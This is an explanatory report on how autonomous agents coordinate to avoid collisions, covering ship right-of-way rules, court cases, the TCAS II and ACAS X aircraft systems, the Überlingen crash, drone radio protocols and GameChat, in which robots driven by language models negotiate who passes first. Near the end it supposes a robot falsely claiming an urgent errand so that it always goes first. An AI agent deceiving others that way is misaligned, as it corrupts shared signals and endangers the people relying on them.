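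Real lights also show red in every direction briefly so that the junction can clear, so an agent that sees red doesn't know whether the other has green. By going instead of waiting, it would gain 2 if both have red and lose 100 if the other has green. It will therefore obey as long as both lights are red at most 50 times as often as only the other is green.

However, the agents must be able to rely on each other to obey the signal. If agents facing red go anyway 1% of the time, the average payoff falls from 0.5 to about −0.5, because a collision has such a large negative payoff. If agents facing red go more than one time in 51, an agent that sees green does better to wait, and the signal no longer coordinates the agents.

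### Differences that assign roles

Ships on the open sea have no traffic lights, but a difference between them can determine which one gives way. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied animals that compete for territory. The owner may fight and the intruder retreat even when the two are equally strong and the territory is worth the same to both. Maynard Smith called a difference like ownership an uncorrelated asymmetry, meaning that it distinguishes the animals without changing what either stands to gain or lose.

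Which agent came from the right is a difference of this kind. Suppose every agent follows the rule that the agent on the right goes and the other yields. If each is on the right half the time, each averages 0.5, as with the light. An agent that always went would average −49.5 against the others, and one that always yielded would average −0.5. The opposite rule, in which the agent on the right yields, would be just as stable.

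A tie-breaking rule gives otherwise identical agents different roles. It works only if both agents can see the difference it relies on and agree on which role it gives each of them. "The larger ship goes first" fails for two sister ships because they are the same size. "First to arrive goes first" fails when two robots reach a doorway almost together and each robot's clock shows that it arrived first.

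### How the COLREGs break ties

The COLREGs are the best-tested convention of this sort, though human crews have done nearly all the testing. Four of the rules cover most encounters between vessels in good visibility. The descriptions below follow the short summaries in *COLREG Rules*.

| Rule | Meeting | Difference between the ships | Who keeps clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | overtaking | one comes up from behind | the overtaking ship |
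| 14 | head-on, both under engine power | none needed | both, by turning to starboard |
| 15 | crossing, both under engine power | one has the other to starboard | the ship that has the other to starboard |
| 18 | ships of different types | ability to manoeuvre | usually the ship that can manoeuvre more freely |

The head-on game has two safe outcomes, and Rule 14 selects the one in which both ships turn right. The ships don't need separate roles because they make the same manoeuvre.

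Rule 15 uses an uncorrelated asymmetry, because being on the right has nothing to do with how well a ship can turn. Ships carry a red light on the port side and a green one on the starboard side, so at night, as with a traffic light, the crew that has to give way sees red and the crew that has to stand on sees green.

Rule 13, the overtaking rule, takes precedence over the others, so a sailing boat that overtakes a freighter must keep clear of it. The web page *RULE 11* defines a ship as overtaking if it comes up from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side. At night, it would see the other's stern light but neither sidelight. Later changes in bearing do not turn an overtaking ship into a crossing one, so the roles stay fixed until it is past and clear.

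The boundary between Rules 13 and 15 is dangerous when a ship approaches from behind and to the right. Suppose ship B is catching up with ship A from almost exactly the limiting angle. If A's officer thinks B is overtaking, A should hold its course. If B's officer thinks the ships are crossing, B should also hold its course, because A is on its port side. If both hold course, they collide. Rule 13 guards against this by requiring a ship that is in doubt about whether it is overtaking to assume that it is, but this protects the ships only if B's officer is in doubt.

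Rule 18 uses a difference that does affect the payoffs, because it makes the ship that can manoeuvre more easily keep clear. Ships that cannot steer properly and those whose work restricts their movements have the highest priority, followed by fishing vessels, sailing vessels and ordinary powered ships. Others must also avoid impeding a ship whose draught confines it to deep water. The rule doesn't settle which of two ships of the same type should give way. Two powered ships then use Rule 14 or 15. If two sailing boats have the wind on different sides, the one with the wind on its port side keeps clear. If they have it on the same side, the upwind boat keeps clear.

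### Belcher's third ship

Phil Belcher's *A Sociological Interpretation of the COLREGS* (2002) considers an encounter in which a third ship causes these two-ship rules to conflict.

Suppose A, B and C are all travelling at 15 knots. A is heading north. B is 4 miles ahead of A and 4 miles to its left, heading east. C is 5 miles ahead of A and 5 miles to its right, heading west. If none of them manoeuvres, A is on course to meet B in 16 minutes and C in 20. Under Rule 15, B must keep clear of A, and A must keep clear of C.

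B turns 30° to starboard to pass behind A. A slows to 5 knots to let C pass ahead, more than 3 miles away. The table shows how close A and B come, assuming ships can change course and speed instantly.

| | B holds its course | B turns 30° to starboard |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its speed** | collision | 1.5 miles |
| **A slows to 5 knots** | 2.5 miles | 0.1 miles |

Either manoeuvre alone would have separated A and B comfortably, but together they bring the ships within about 200 metres. A has broken its duty to hold its speed for B, but holding it would have broken its duty to C. B's crew could have predicted the problem only by noticing C and working out that A had to avoid it.

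If A had turned 60° to starboard instead of slowing down, it would have stayed more than 3 miles from both ships, even with B's turn. Rule 15 assigned the roles correctly within each pair, but roles alone do not determine which manoeuvre a ship will choose.

Three ships can also meet with none having priority over both of the others. If they are evenly spaced around a circle and all heading for the centre, each has one ship 30° to the right of its bow and another 30° to the left. Each must then give way to the ship on its right and stand on for the ship on its left. Rule 18 cannot produce this loop among ships of three different types, because it ranks the types in a single order.

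Belcher extended his conclusion beyond encounters with three ships, arguing that no rule states all the conditions of its own use. An officer always needs further understanding to decide whether a rule applies, and if that understanding is written down as another rule, the officer must decide whether that rule applies too. On this view, better drafting cannot make the COLREGs coordinate ships reliably. Belcher proposed separating the traffic so that ships depend less on guessing how others read the rules.

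The case for this view also draws on casualty figures for head-on meetings. Collisions between ships that should have followed a rule as simple as Rule 14 suggest that clear wording may not be enough, but a count of them cannot show whether crews were unable to interpret the rule or failed to apply it. Such a count would include the KIVELI collision, in which the judge found a poor look-out as well as conflicting manoeuvres. Calculating a collision rate would also require the number of head-on meetings that ended safely.

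With separate lanes, ships travelling in opposite directions no longer have to choose which side to pass on, which removes a whole class of conflicts. But ships must still join, cross and leave the lanes, and the rules for doing so are as incomplete as any others.

There is also a good case for clearer rules. Belcher's argument applies to every written rule, including the many that people follow daily without trouble. A convention can work despite gaps if everyone fills them in the same way, and training and court decisions help people do that. A rule stating which duty comes first when two conflict would have helped A's and B's crews, even if it left other encounters unsettled. Separation seems best suited to crowded straits, and clearer priorities to open water where nobody can mark out lanes.

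### Ever Smart and Alexandra 1

Even a meeting of two ships can leave experts unsure which rule applies. On the night of 11 February 2015, the container ship Ever Smart and the laden tanker Alexandra 1, both under the control of human crews, collided just outside the channel to Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates. Ever Smart was leaving port through the channel. Alexandra 1 was waiting for a pilot and moving towards the channel entrance at about two knots on a varying course. For about 23 minutes, each crew could see the other ship approaching on a steady bearing.

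The tanker Alexandra 1 had Ever Smart on its starboard side, so it had to keep clear if the crossing rule applied. The High Court held in 2017 that the rule did not apply, because Ever Smart was in a narrow channel that Alexandra 1 was preparing to enter, and the separate rule for narrow channels applied instead. The court also thought the crossing rule required Alexandra 1 to be on a steady course, which it was not. The judge put 80% of the blame on Ever Smart, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

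The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with both courts, for reasons set out in its press summary, *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)* (2021). An officer can measure another ship's bearing with a compass or radar, but may not be able to tell whether that ship is holding a steady course. The judges also rejected the tanker owners' argument that good seamanship would fill any gap left by the crossing rule. They considered it safer for both crews to know which ship must keep clear than for each to take seamanlike action without knowing what the other will do. Both reasons fit a coordination game, where a tie-breaker has to rest on something that both players can see.

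The court held that the narrow-channel rule displaces the crossing rule only once an approaching ship is on its final approach and shaping its course to enter on the correct side. Alexandra 1 was still waiting, so the crossing rule applied. This exception is harder to apply from another ship, because an officer who sees a tanker moving slowly towards a channel entrance has to judge whether it is entering or waiting.

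The case then went back to the original trial judge, Sir Nigel Teare (2022), who changed the split to 70:30, with Ever Smart still mostly at fault. Teare noted that his earlier view had been the conventional one and that judges who knew the regulations exceptionally well had supported it. Specialists disagreed for years about which rule applied, so two officers with 23 minutes to decide might easily disagree too.

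The two masters' mistakes, rather than the legal disagreement, explain the collision. The tanker's master overheard a radio conversation between a tug and port control and mistook the tug for Ever Smart. He therefore expected Ever Smart to turn to port as it left the channel. This made no sense to him, but he delayed his own turn to starboard without asking about it. Ever Smart was on the wrong side of the channel, and its master kept no look-out for the last six minutes. He probably assumed that the ships would pass port to port. A clearer rule would have told the tanker's master what to do, but it could not have made Ever Smart's master keep a look-out.

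Teare also had to decide what "early" action meant. He found that the tanker's master should have recognised the steady bearing 18 minutes before the collision, and that 13 minutes before was about the latest time for early and substantial action. His nautical assessors advised that the tanker should have planned to pass at least three cables (about 550 metres) away. The court worked out these figures for one encounter, seven years after it happened.

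### Putting numbers on the rules

A ship's computer needs a numerical definition of terms such as "safe distance" before an encounter, but *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that no standard one exists. One approach it describes uses fuzzy logic, which can treat a distance as partly safe instead of either safe or unsafe. This avoids a sudden switch at an arbitrary limit, but the programmer still has to choose how quickly safety decreases as the ships get closer, and another programmer may choose differently.

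The angle that separates head-on from crossing meetings shows what can happen. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which applies real-time monitoring to ships' rules, treats an approach as head-on if it comes from within 10° either side of the bow. Verma, Varghese and colleagues, in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, divide the horizon into 32 sectors and label only one of them "ahead". With equal sectors, it would extend only about 5.6° either side. (MASS stands for maritime autonomous surface ships.)

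Suppose that A and B are on a collision course at equal speeds, and that A sees B 8° to its right while B sees A 8° to its left. A's program uses the 10° limit, so it classifies the meeting as head-on and turns A to starboard, assuming that B will also turn to starboard. B's program uses the narrower limit, so it classifies the meeting as a crossing and holds B's course. The ships pass with less room than A's program planned for, but they do not turn into each other, because A would have turned to starboard under either rule. A mismatch between crossing and overtaking is more dangerous, because both ships may hold course and speed.

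Other researchers have turned "early" into a deadline. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) adapts Krasowski and Althoff's formal version of the rules. Once an encounter has persisted, a give-way ship must make its manoeuvre within a set time, and the risk of collision must be gone within twice that time. A program can check both conditions. These conditions make a ship's duty precise, but the other ship can rely on the deadline only if its crew knows the time limit or its computer has it stored.

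"Good seamanship" is harder to reduce to a number, because it often means knowing which rule should give way. Verma and colleagues encoded that knowledge in nine tiers of logic. Their program first checks for an emergency, then considers the types of ship, the visibility and any channel or traffic lane before deciding whether the ships are overtaking, meeting head-on or crossing. Later tiers resolve clashes between rules, check the remaining risk, choose signals and record the reasoning. The researchers traced the program's reasoning through three scenarios, one with several ships, and reported that it reproduced experts' decisions. These scenarios demonstrate the program more than they test it. The tiers also depend on the programmers' reading of the law. One entry cites Ever Smart for the priority of ships constrained by their draught, but the Supreme Court's summary deals only with the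 crossing and narrow-channel rules.

The games in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* use a partial order, in which some duties outrank others and some pairs have no ranking, so regulators do not have to rank every duty. For example, two robots meeting in a narrow corridor might have to avoid a collision above all, while also keeping a good clearance and staying inside a marked area. If the law does not rank the last two, a path with too little clearance is neither better nor worse than one that leaves the area. A manufacturer may add its own preferences, and the researchers proved that these can only remove equilibria, so they never make an illegal outcome acceptable.

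They tested the method on seven encounters, each involving two to four ships, including the kind of conflict Belcher described. They could explain every broken rule. Either a duty of higher or unranked priority had forced the breach, or no available manoeuvre could have satisfied the rule. The method handles Belcher's encounter better than leaving each crew to improvise, but if several legal equilibria remain, the ships still have to settle on the same one.

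Ships that share a program can avoid much of this difficulty. In simulations for *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), ships that all followed one rule-based model never collided, and about 98% reached their destinations. In a head-on meeting, the two ships made exactly the same control inputs. The researchers also tested the model in 2,000 encounters with a moving vessel that it did not control. Collisions then occurred when the other vessel did not react as the rules require, at a rate comparable to the roughly 3% that earlier work had reported for a container ship.

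The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory.

Under the code, whose text is in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), autonomous ships should comply with the COLREGs and have no privilege over conventional ships. A crew that meets an autonomous ship can therefore use Rules 13 to 18 without knowing whether a person or a computer is making its decisions. Each autonomous ship should also have a human master, on board or ashore, with the means to intervene.

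Decisions to change course or speed should be "timely", and an avoiding action should not create another situation with intolerable risk. The second requirement would matter to ship A when it meets B and C. But the provisions on collision avoidance give no distances, angles or deadlines, so two manufacturers can follow them and still choose different values.

The IMO scheduled work on a trial phase for December 2026, to gather experience with the code before making it binding. It expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

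## How do agents agree on manoeuvres by exchanging messages?

Two identical agents may have no visible difference that determines which of them does what. *Collision Avoidance of Two Autonomous Quadcopters* (Smyrnakis, Aitken and Veres, 2016) describes two small drones that faced this problem while flying in opposite directions, each able to take a high or low path. The drones sent no messages. Each used a camera to check whether the other was at the same height, predicted the other's next choice from its past ones, and picked the opposite. Both started low and took two eight-second rounds to learn each other's choice. Both then climbed, so they were still in conflict.

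If one drone had announced that it was climbing, the other could have stayed where it was. But if both had announced a climb at the same moment, they would also have needed a tie-breaking rule.

### How TCAS II chooses opposite manoeuvres

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II, has both an announcement and a tie-breaking rule, and at least 25,000 aircraft carry it. The same type of equipment gave the "Traffic, traffic" alert in the airliner over the Potomac. A computer in each aircraft selects a climb or a descent, and human pilots usually fly it. Katz (2025) lists TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, among the solutions that regulators have validated and accepted. The process repeats about once a second. EUROCONTROL, the organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe, describes it in its *ACAS Guide* (2025).

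Coordination between aircraft begins with surveillance. Aircraft carry transponders, which are radios that reply automatically to signals from other aircraft and from the ground. The modern kind, Mode S, also broadcasts the aircraft's 24-bit address once a second. A TCAS unit on another aircraft picks up the address and sends a query to that transponder. The unit calculates the distance from the time the reply takes to arrive, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. The normal range is 14 nautical miles. In crowded airspace the units transmit less to limit interference, and the range can fall to about 4.5 miles.

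The antennas measure direction too poorly for TCAS II to advise turns, so it advises only climbs and descents. It also can't rely on the full formula for the closest point of approach, which needs directions. Instead it assumes that the aircraft are on a collision course and estimates the time left from their distance *r* and closing speed *c*:

time = (*r* − *D*²/*r*)/*c*.

*D* is a safety distance that grows with altitude. Without it, the estimate would be distance divided by closing speed, which would give a very late warning when two aircraft drift together slowly. At a closing speed of 20 knots, they would be less than 0.2 nautical miles apart before the estimate fell to 35 seconds. With *D* set to 1.1 nautical miles, the value for most high-altitude flight, the estimate reaches 35 seconds at 1.2 nautical miles.

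When the time falls below a first threshold and the aircraft are also close in height, or converging on the same height, the crew hears a traffic alert. This prepares them and helps them look for the other aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre yet. At a second threshold they get a resolution advisory to climb, descend, level off or avoid certain vertical speeds.

| Altitude | Traffic alert | Resolution advisory |
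|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 feet above the ground | 25 s | 15 s |
| 5,000–10,000 feet | 40 s | 25 s |
| 20,000–42,000 feet | 48 s | 35 s |

To choose between up and down, TCAS II calculates where the aircraft would be at their closest point if its own pilots climbed at 1,500 feet per minute, and if they descended at that rate, assuming they take five seconds to react. It normally picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation otherwise. Then it chooses the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation.

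Suppose two airliners are flying level at the same height, 35 seconds from a collision. An aircraft that follows a standard climb or descent will move about 710 feet vertically in that time, so the vertical gap between them depends on what both aircraft do.

| | B climbs | B stays level | B descends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A climbs** | 0 feet | 710 feet | 1,420 feet |
| **A descends** | 1,420 feet | 710 feet | 0 feet |

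At that altitude, TCAS II is designed to create a gap of at least 600 feet, so either crew could avoid the collision alone. But if both aircraft climb or both descend, they are back on a collision course.

Aircraft send each other messages to avoid both going up or both going down. Before choosing a direction, each unit checks whether it has received a message from the other aircraft. An aircraft that has chosen to go up transmits a message that restricts the other to going down, and repeats it at least once a second while the threat lasts. The other unit does not answer, but takes the message into account when it chooses. EUROCONTROL thinks "coordination" may be a misleading word for this, because the aircraft announce their intent rather than negotiate.

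The two units usually detect the threat at slightly different moments, so the first to detect it chooses a manoeuvre and the second chooses a compatible one. Often the second never needs an advisory. In just over nine million flight hours in Europe's busiest airspace, EUROCONTROL found 1,072 encounters with at least one advisory, and both aircraft received one in only 170 of them.

If both TCAS II units detect the threat at the same time, they may both choose to climb. The aircraft with the lower address then keeps its choice and the other reverses, which can happen in the next one-second cycle. The address is an uncorrelated asymmetry, like being on the right at a crossing.

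The rule works only if the two aircraft have different addresses. Each airframe should have its own, but EUROCONTROL mentions rare reports of aircraft flying with the wrong address programmed into the transponder. If two aircraft had the same address, the result would be worse than an unbroken tie, because a TCAS unit ignores any aircraft that transmits the same address as its own.

In an encounter with several aircraft, each pair exchanges its own messages. The unit then looks for one manoeuvre that avoids all the other aircraft, such as passing above them all or flying between them. This manoeuvre may not keep the full gap from each one. Fewer than 1% of advisories involve more than one threat, so this is a much smaller problem for airliners than it was for Belcher's three ships.

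### A third voice at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. Both aircraft had human crews and TCAS II. The two TCAS units had agreed on compatible manoeuvres, with the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The air traffic controller did not know about either advisory and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

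The controller's instruction could have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS advisories would have done so if both crews had obeyed. As with Belcher's ships A and B, each solution was workable alone, but the two conflicted. The messages between the aircraft could not prevent this because they described the manoeuvre the Tupolev's equipment had selected, not the one its crew were flying.

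The crew had a reason to trust the controller, who could see more of the traffic than they could. But a controller cannot be expected to know about an advisory until the pilots report it. EUROCONTROL warns that pilots who receive conflicting instructions may assume that the controller already knows and has a better solution.

Much the same thing had happened 17 months earlier near Yaizu in Japan. A controller told the crew of a Boeing 747 to descend just as TCAS told them to climb. They descended, and so did the crew of the DC-10 they were trying to avoid, who were following TCAS. Both crews saw the danger and swerved at the last moment. The two aircraft, which were carrying 677 people in total, missed each other, but the violent manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747.

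TCAS II was supposed to handle a crew that did not follow its advisory. Version 7.0, in use at Überlingen, could reverse both advisories during an encounter, so that the Boeing would climb and the Tupolev descend. But it failed to do so when converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, which can easily happen when both are descending. EUROCONTROL counted eight more such cases in European airspace in the five years after the collision.

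Version 7.1 corrected the fault. It checks whether the aircraft are still converging vertically despite the advisory. If only one crew is complying, it reverses that crew's advisory and changes the other crew's advisory to match what they are already doing. This overrides the rule about addresses, since the aircraft with the lower address may be the one whose crew is not complying.

The new logic reverses an advisory only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first one and at least four seconds remain before the closest approach, because pilots need that time to respond. These limits leave a window of about 21 seconds in which to reverse the advisory with a 35-second warning, but only about one second with the 15-second warning used near the ground. Europe required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on all large civil aeroplanes from December 2015, more than 13 years after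 the collision.

Under current procedures, pilots must follow an advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They report the advisory by saying "TCAS RA". The controller answers "Roger" and must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that pilots do not always follow advisories.

An agreement between two agents is safe only if anyone else who can redirect them either takes part in it or gives instructions that rank below it. At Überlingen, the controller was not part of the agreement, and one crew put the controller's instruction first. Informing the controller helps, but it takes time. Some countries show advisories on controllers' screens automatically, but with a delay of up to several seconds, and TCAS may have reversed an advisory by the time it appears. If pilots know beforehand that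 advisories take priority over the controller's instructions, that rule works even when the controller never hears about the advisory.

Controllers can also avoid contradicting TCAS II by telling aircraft to turn instead of climb or descend, because its advisories are only vertical. EUROCONTROL recommends this when two aircraft are dangerously close and neither crew has reported an advisory. Pilots who are already following an advisory may be unable to turn as well, in which case they will follow the advisory.

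On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the advisory, or the pilot can fly it manually. In September 2021, the autopilot function was active on about a third of A330s and about a third of A320-family aircraft.

### What ACAS X changes

ACAS X replaces the fixed thresholds of TCAS II with a large table of penalties calculated in advance. Its designers assigned penalties to near collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversals, then used a model of how aircraft move to work out the best action for each situation. In flight, the system estimates where both aircraft might be, allowing for sensor errors, and selects whichever action, including doing nothing, has the lowest expected penalty.

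A simplified example shows how penalties determine when a system issues an alert. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 10 for an alert, and an alert would remove the danger completely. An alert is then worthwhile once the risk of collision exceeds one in a thousand. If the penalty for an alert were 20, the system would wait until the risk exceeded one in five hundred.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, accepts the new system as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1 in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*, and expects it to produce fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. In Europe, large civil aeroplanes have been allowed to carry either system since March 2025, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025).

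ACAS X may alert a crew when TCAS II would not, or at a different time. Aircraft with different systems can still agree on manoeuvres, because both systems use the same messages to rule out a direction and both use aircraft addresses to break ties. The systems can assess danger differently as long as they interpret each other's messages in the same way.

The family has several versions:

| Version | Intended for | Manoeuvres | Agreement with other aircraft |
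|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | airliners and other large aircraft | climb or descend, usually at 1,500 feet per minute | up or down, with TCAS II, Xa and Xu |
| ACAS Xu | larger drones | climb or descend at 1,000 feet per minute, turn, or both | up or down with TCAS II and Xa, and also left or right with Xu |
| ACAS sXu | small drones | climb or descend at 500 feet per minute, turn, or both | none with TCAS II or Xa, but possible between small drones |

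ACAS Xo is an optional addition to Xa for aircraft that fly close together on purpose, for example when landing on parallel runways. The pilot selects one nearby aircraft, and the system changes or suppresses its alerts about that aircraft only.

ACAS Xu can be set up to fly its advisories automatically. sXu normally does so, and should start a manoeuvre within one second, whereas TCAS II allows a pilot five. When the response is automatic, the manoeuvre no longer depends on a pilot following the advisory, which one crew at Überlingen did not do.

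Small drones with sXu are not expected to carry transponders, so airliners' equipment cannot detect them and the drones have to do all the avoiding. They can do that without agreement if an airliner keeps to its path, but they cannot detect an advisory that another aircraft has just triggered in the airliner's cockpit. EUROCONTROL noted in April 2025 that neither drone version was yet approved in European airspace and that the planned radio link between small drones was not available.

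### Proposals that expire

In *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation*, Sabet (2026) built and tested a direct vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio link between drones. The link is meant for conflicts that arise after take-off, when operators have too little time to reserve new airspace but the drones can still avoid a last-second swerve.

Each drone broadcasts a beacon ten times a second. It contains the drone's position and speed, its plan for the next few seconds, the quality of its sensor and navigation data, and how much freedom it has to manoeuvre. Neighbouring drones use this to predict conflicts. The plan is a forecast, and the drone may still change it.

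When drones need a firmer arrangement, they use four types of event message. Suppose two drones are heading for the same landing pad. A *propose* message suggests which should land first, and a *commit* message confirms the arrangement for a limited time. If the pad is suddenly blocked, an *abort* message cancels it. A *clear* message marks the end, so the next drone can use the pad.

The protocol accounts for the loss of any of these messages. If a proposal gets no reply, the drone goes back to predicting its neighbour's behaviour from beacons. If a commit message is lost, the intended receiver does not assume an agreement exists. Commitments also expire after a time limit. When their information is stale, drones leave more room for error, rely on fewer neighbours and admit fewer drones to a shared landing pad. If the predicted gap becomes too small, ordinary collision avoidance takes over.

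Sabet tested the radios in flight on up to six drones, with no ground station relaying the messages. Most of the evidence comes from simulations based on those flights. The whole campaign comprised 141,944 runs, including some in which real drones avoided simulated traffic. It compared three arrangements:

- planning before flight, with new permission needed for changes in the air
- a local controller in each drone that predicted and avoided conflicts, but had no radio link
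- the same kind of local controller with the link

All three had last-resort collision avoidance. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | Drones per km² | Compared with | Without link | With link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted landing pad: longest queue | 50 | planning only | 17 | 4 |
| Disrupted landing pad: abandoned landings | 50 | planning only | 29 | 3 |
| Disrupted landing pad: closest pass | 50 | planning only | 0.65 m | 12.92 m |
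| Poor sensing: times a drone lost track of another | 150 | local controller | 14,636 | 201 |
| Poor sensing: conflicts | 150 | local controller | 21.33 | 1.00 |
| Severe radio problems: flights completed per hour | 150 | planning only | 840 | 507 |

The landing-pad results cannot all be credited to the messages, because the drones that used only planning also lacked the local controller. Another test separated the two effects by flying uncooperative aircraft among the drones, at 50 drones per square kilometre. Drones with only planning had 42 conflicts with these intruders, drones with the local controller but no messages had six, and drones with the controller and messages had none. Most of the improvement came from letting drones respond locally. The results for poor sensing are better evidence for the effect of messages, since both sides of that comparison had a local controller.

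At the density in the last row, drones with the link completed 853 flights per hour even in good radio conditions, compared with 1,152 for drones with planning only. The higher rate with planning only came from making drones wait, for more than two minutes on average. The linked drones had no such waits, but they triggered last-resort avoidance about 700 times.

Radio traffic is one reason for the decline. At 50 drones per square kilometre, 82–85% of messages reached their intended neighbours. The figure fell to 71–75% at 100 drones, 55–60% at 150 and 31% at 250. If we take the lowest figure at each density and assume that losses are independent, a drone would miss three beacons in a row from a given neighbour about 0.6% of the time at 50 drones, 9% at 150 and 33% at 250. At the highest density, an event message sent only once would probably not arrive.

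The system has no single density at which it falls back. Sabet found the link usable at 50 drones per square kilometre unless radio conditions were severe. Between 100 and 150, its usefulness depended on the situation, and the drones relied increasingly on fallback behaviour. At 150, drones around the disrupted landing pad came within 0.45–0.71 metres of each other, and deadlocks became much more common. Sabet used 250 as a breakdown test and did not suggest operating at that density. These figures apply to one set of radios and one controller, and the simulations estimated how buildings block signals rather than using measurements from a city.

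### Negotiating in ordinary language

Sabet's drones can reach an agreement only if their makers have built in the same message types. *GAMECHAT* (Mahadevan, Zhang and Chandra, 2025) avoids this requirement by having robots talk in English. Robots from different manufacturers could negotiate without a special protocol, and people could join in.

In the main experiments, two simulated robots approach a doorway or a crossing that only one can pass through at a time. Each robot has a private errand, such as taking someone to hospital, to the airport or to a grocery store. Each uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to exchange messages with the other until they agree whose errand is more urgent. That robot goes first at full speed, and the other slows just enough to arrive as the first one leaves. They stop exchanging messages if they haven't agreed after sending four each.

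The robots have a rule for when they haven't agreed in time. The one that would reach the shared point sooner goes first. If it is a distance *d*₁ away and has length *l*, and both robots have a top speed *v*, it will clear the point after (*d*₁ + *l*)/*v*. The other robot, at a distance *d*₂, should therefore travel at

*d*₂*v*/(*d*₁ + *l*).

Suppose the first robot is 2 metres away and 0.2 metres long, the second is 2.1 metres away, and the top speed is 0.3 metres per second. The second robot needs to slow only to about 0.286 metres per second.

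Mahadevan and colleagues proved that neither robot gains by breaking this rule. The first is already travelling as fast as it can, and the second would collide if it went faster. If the second threatened to go at full speed to make the first slow down, the first would have no reason to believe it, because if the first kept going, the second would be better off slowing down than crashing. Game theorists call an equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats subgame perfect.

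The proof assumes that the robots are never exactly the same distance from the point, because small disturbances will always make their distances differ. In practice, sensor errors could lead each robot to calculate that it is the closer one, much as clock errors can make a first-come rule fail.

The researchers ran 18 versions of each scenario. The table compares GameChat with SMG-CBF, an earlier method for preventing collisions and deadlocks. The last row shows the least favourable case, in which the robots began exchanging messages only once they were already in conflict.

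| Method | Doorway: time for both to arrive | Crossing: time for both to arrive | More urgent robot went first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMG-CBF | 12.4 s | 15.0 s | 50% |
| GameChat's fallback rule alone | 11.3 s | 11.6 s | 50% |
| GameChat with conversation | 11.6 s | 11.9 s | 100% |

None of these methods produced a collision or a deadlock. Conversation took about 21% less time than SMG-CBF at the crossing and 6% less at the doorway, but the fallback rule alone was slightly faster still. The benefit of conversation was getting the order right, though it added about a third of a second.

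That order was fairly easy to find in the tests. In the two-robot runs, one errand was always more urgent than the other, so the robots never had to choose between two hospital trips. Early versions of the models lost track of their errands or the agreement they had just reached, until the researchers rewrote the instructions. In groups of three to five, each robot announced its errand and ranked all the errands, and the group combined the rankings. The order was correct in every run, although the last robot took longer to arrive in larger groups.

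A conversation lasted 2.8 seconds on average. A robot moving at 0.3 metres per second covers less than a metre in that time. Two airliners closing at 900 knots would cover 0.7 nautical miles. Near the ground, the conversation would take up almost a fifth of the 15 seconds that TCAS II gives them. Ordinary language suits encounters that agents can anticipate, or slow ones where the fallback rule can keep them apart while they talk.

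### Lost, late and false messages

TCAS II repeats its choice every second, so if one message is lost, the other aircraft can still receive a later one. Sabet's commitments expire, which limits how long one drone can act on an agreement that the other never received. Asking for confirmation would not fully solve the problem of lost messages, because the confirmation can also get lost.

A late message can be as useless as a missing one. Sabet required messages to arrive within 250 milliseconds. In the most severe radio test, which added about that much delay, 82% of messages still got through at 50 drones per square kilometre, but 76% missed the deadline. Counting only received messages would therefore make the link seem to work well.

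False messages are more dangerous because they can make drones act on an agreement that does not exist. In one test by Sabet, at 50 drones per square kilometre, drones that checked who had sent each message and whether it was recent rejected all 166,744 forgeries. Without the checks, the drones accepted 163,874 forgeries. These checks don't catch errors in a drone's estimate of its own position. ACAS Xa therefore compares the positions that other aircraft broadcast with its own measurements, and uses the measurements if the two don't match.

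Neither kind of check would catch a robot that lies about its errand. GameChat's language models were honest by default, and Mahadevan and colleagues left deliberate deception for future work. A robot that always claimed to be going to hospital would always go first, and once others copied it, the messages would no longer show which errands were urgent. TCAS II is less open to this kind of lie because it breaks ties using an address assigned to the airframe, regardless of how urgent the journey is.

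Some agents lack the equipment to send messages. TCAS II can still advise a crew about an aircraft without TCAS, provided that its transponder reports its altitude. The equipped crew must then avoid the other aircraft alone. In the earlier example, this would still produce a gap of 710 feet if the other aircraft stayed level. However, the other pilot might see the danger and also climb, since no message has ruled that out. Version 7.1 monitors for this and can reverse its advisory. If the other aircraft has no transponder, or has it switched off, TCAS II gives no warning.

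## When must each agent act, and how closely must actions be timed?

Two agents can agree on who gives way and which way to turn, and still collide because one of them acts too late or too soon. An agent must act while there is still room for the action to work and time for others to notice it. Agents that take turns must all follow the same order. An agent that has booked a place for a particular time must arrive then or give up the place. Ships in open water depend mostly on acting early enough, while cars at a busy junction and drones over a city also need an order and a timetable.

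### When the COLREGs require action

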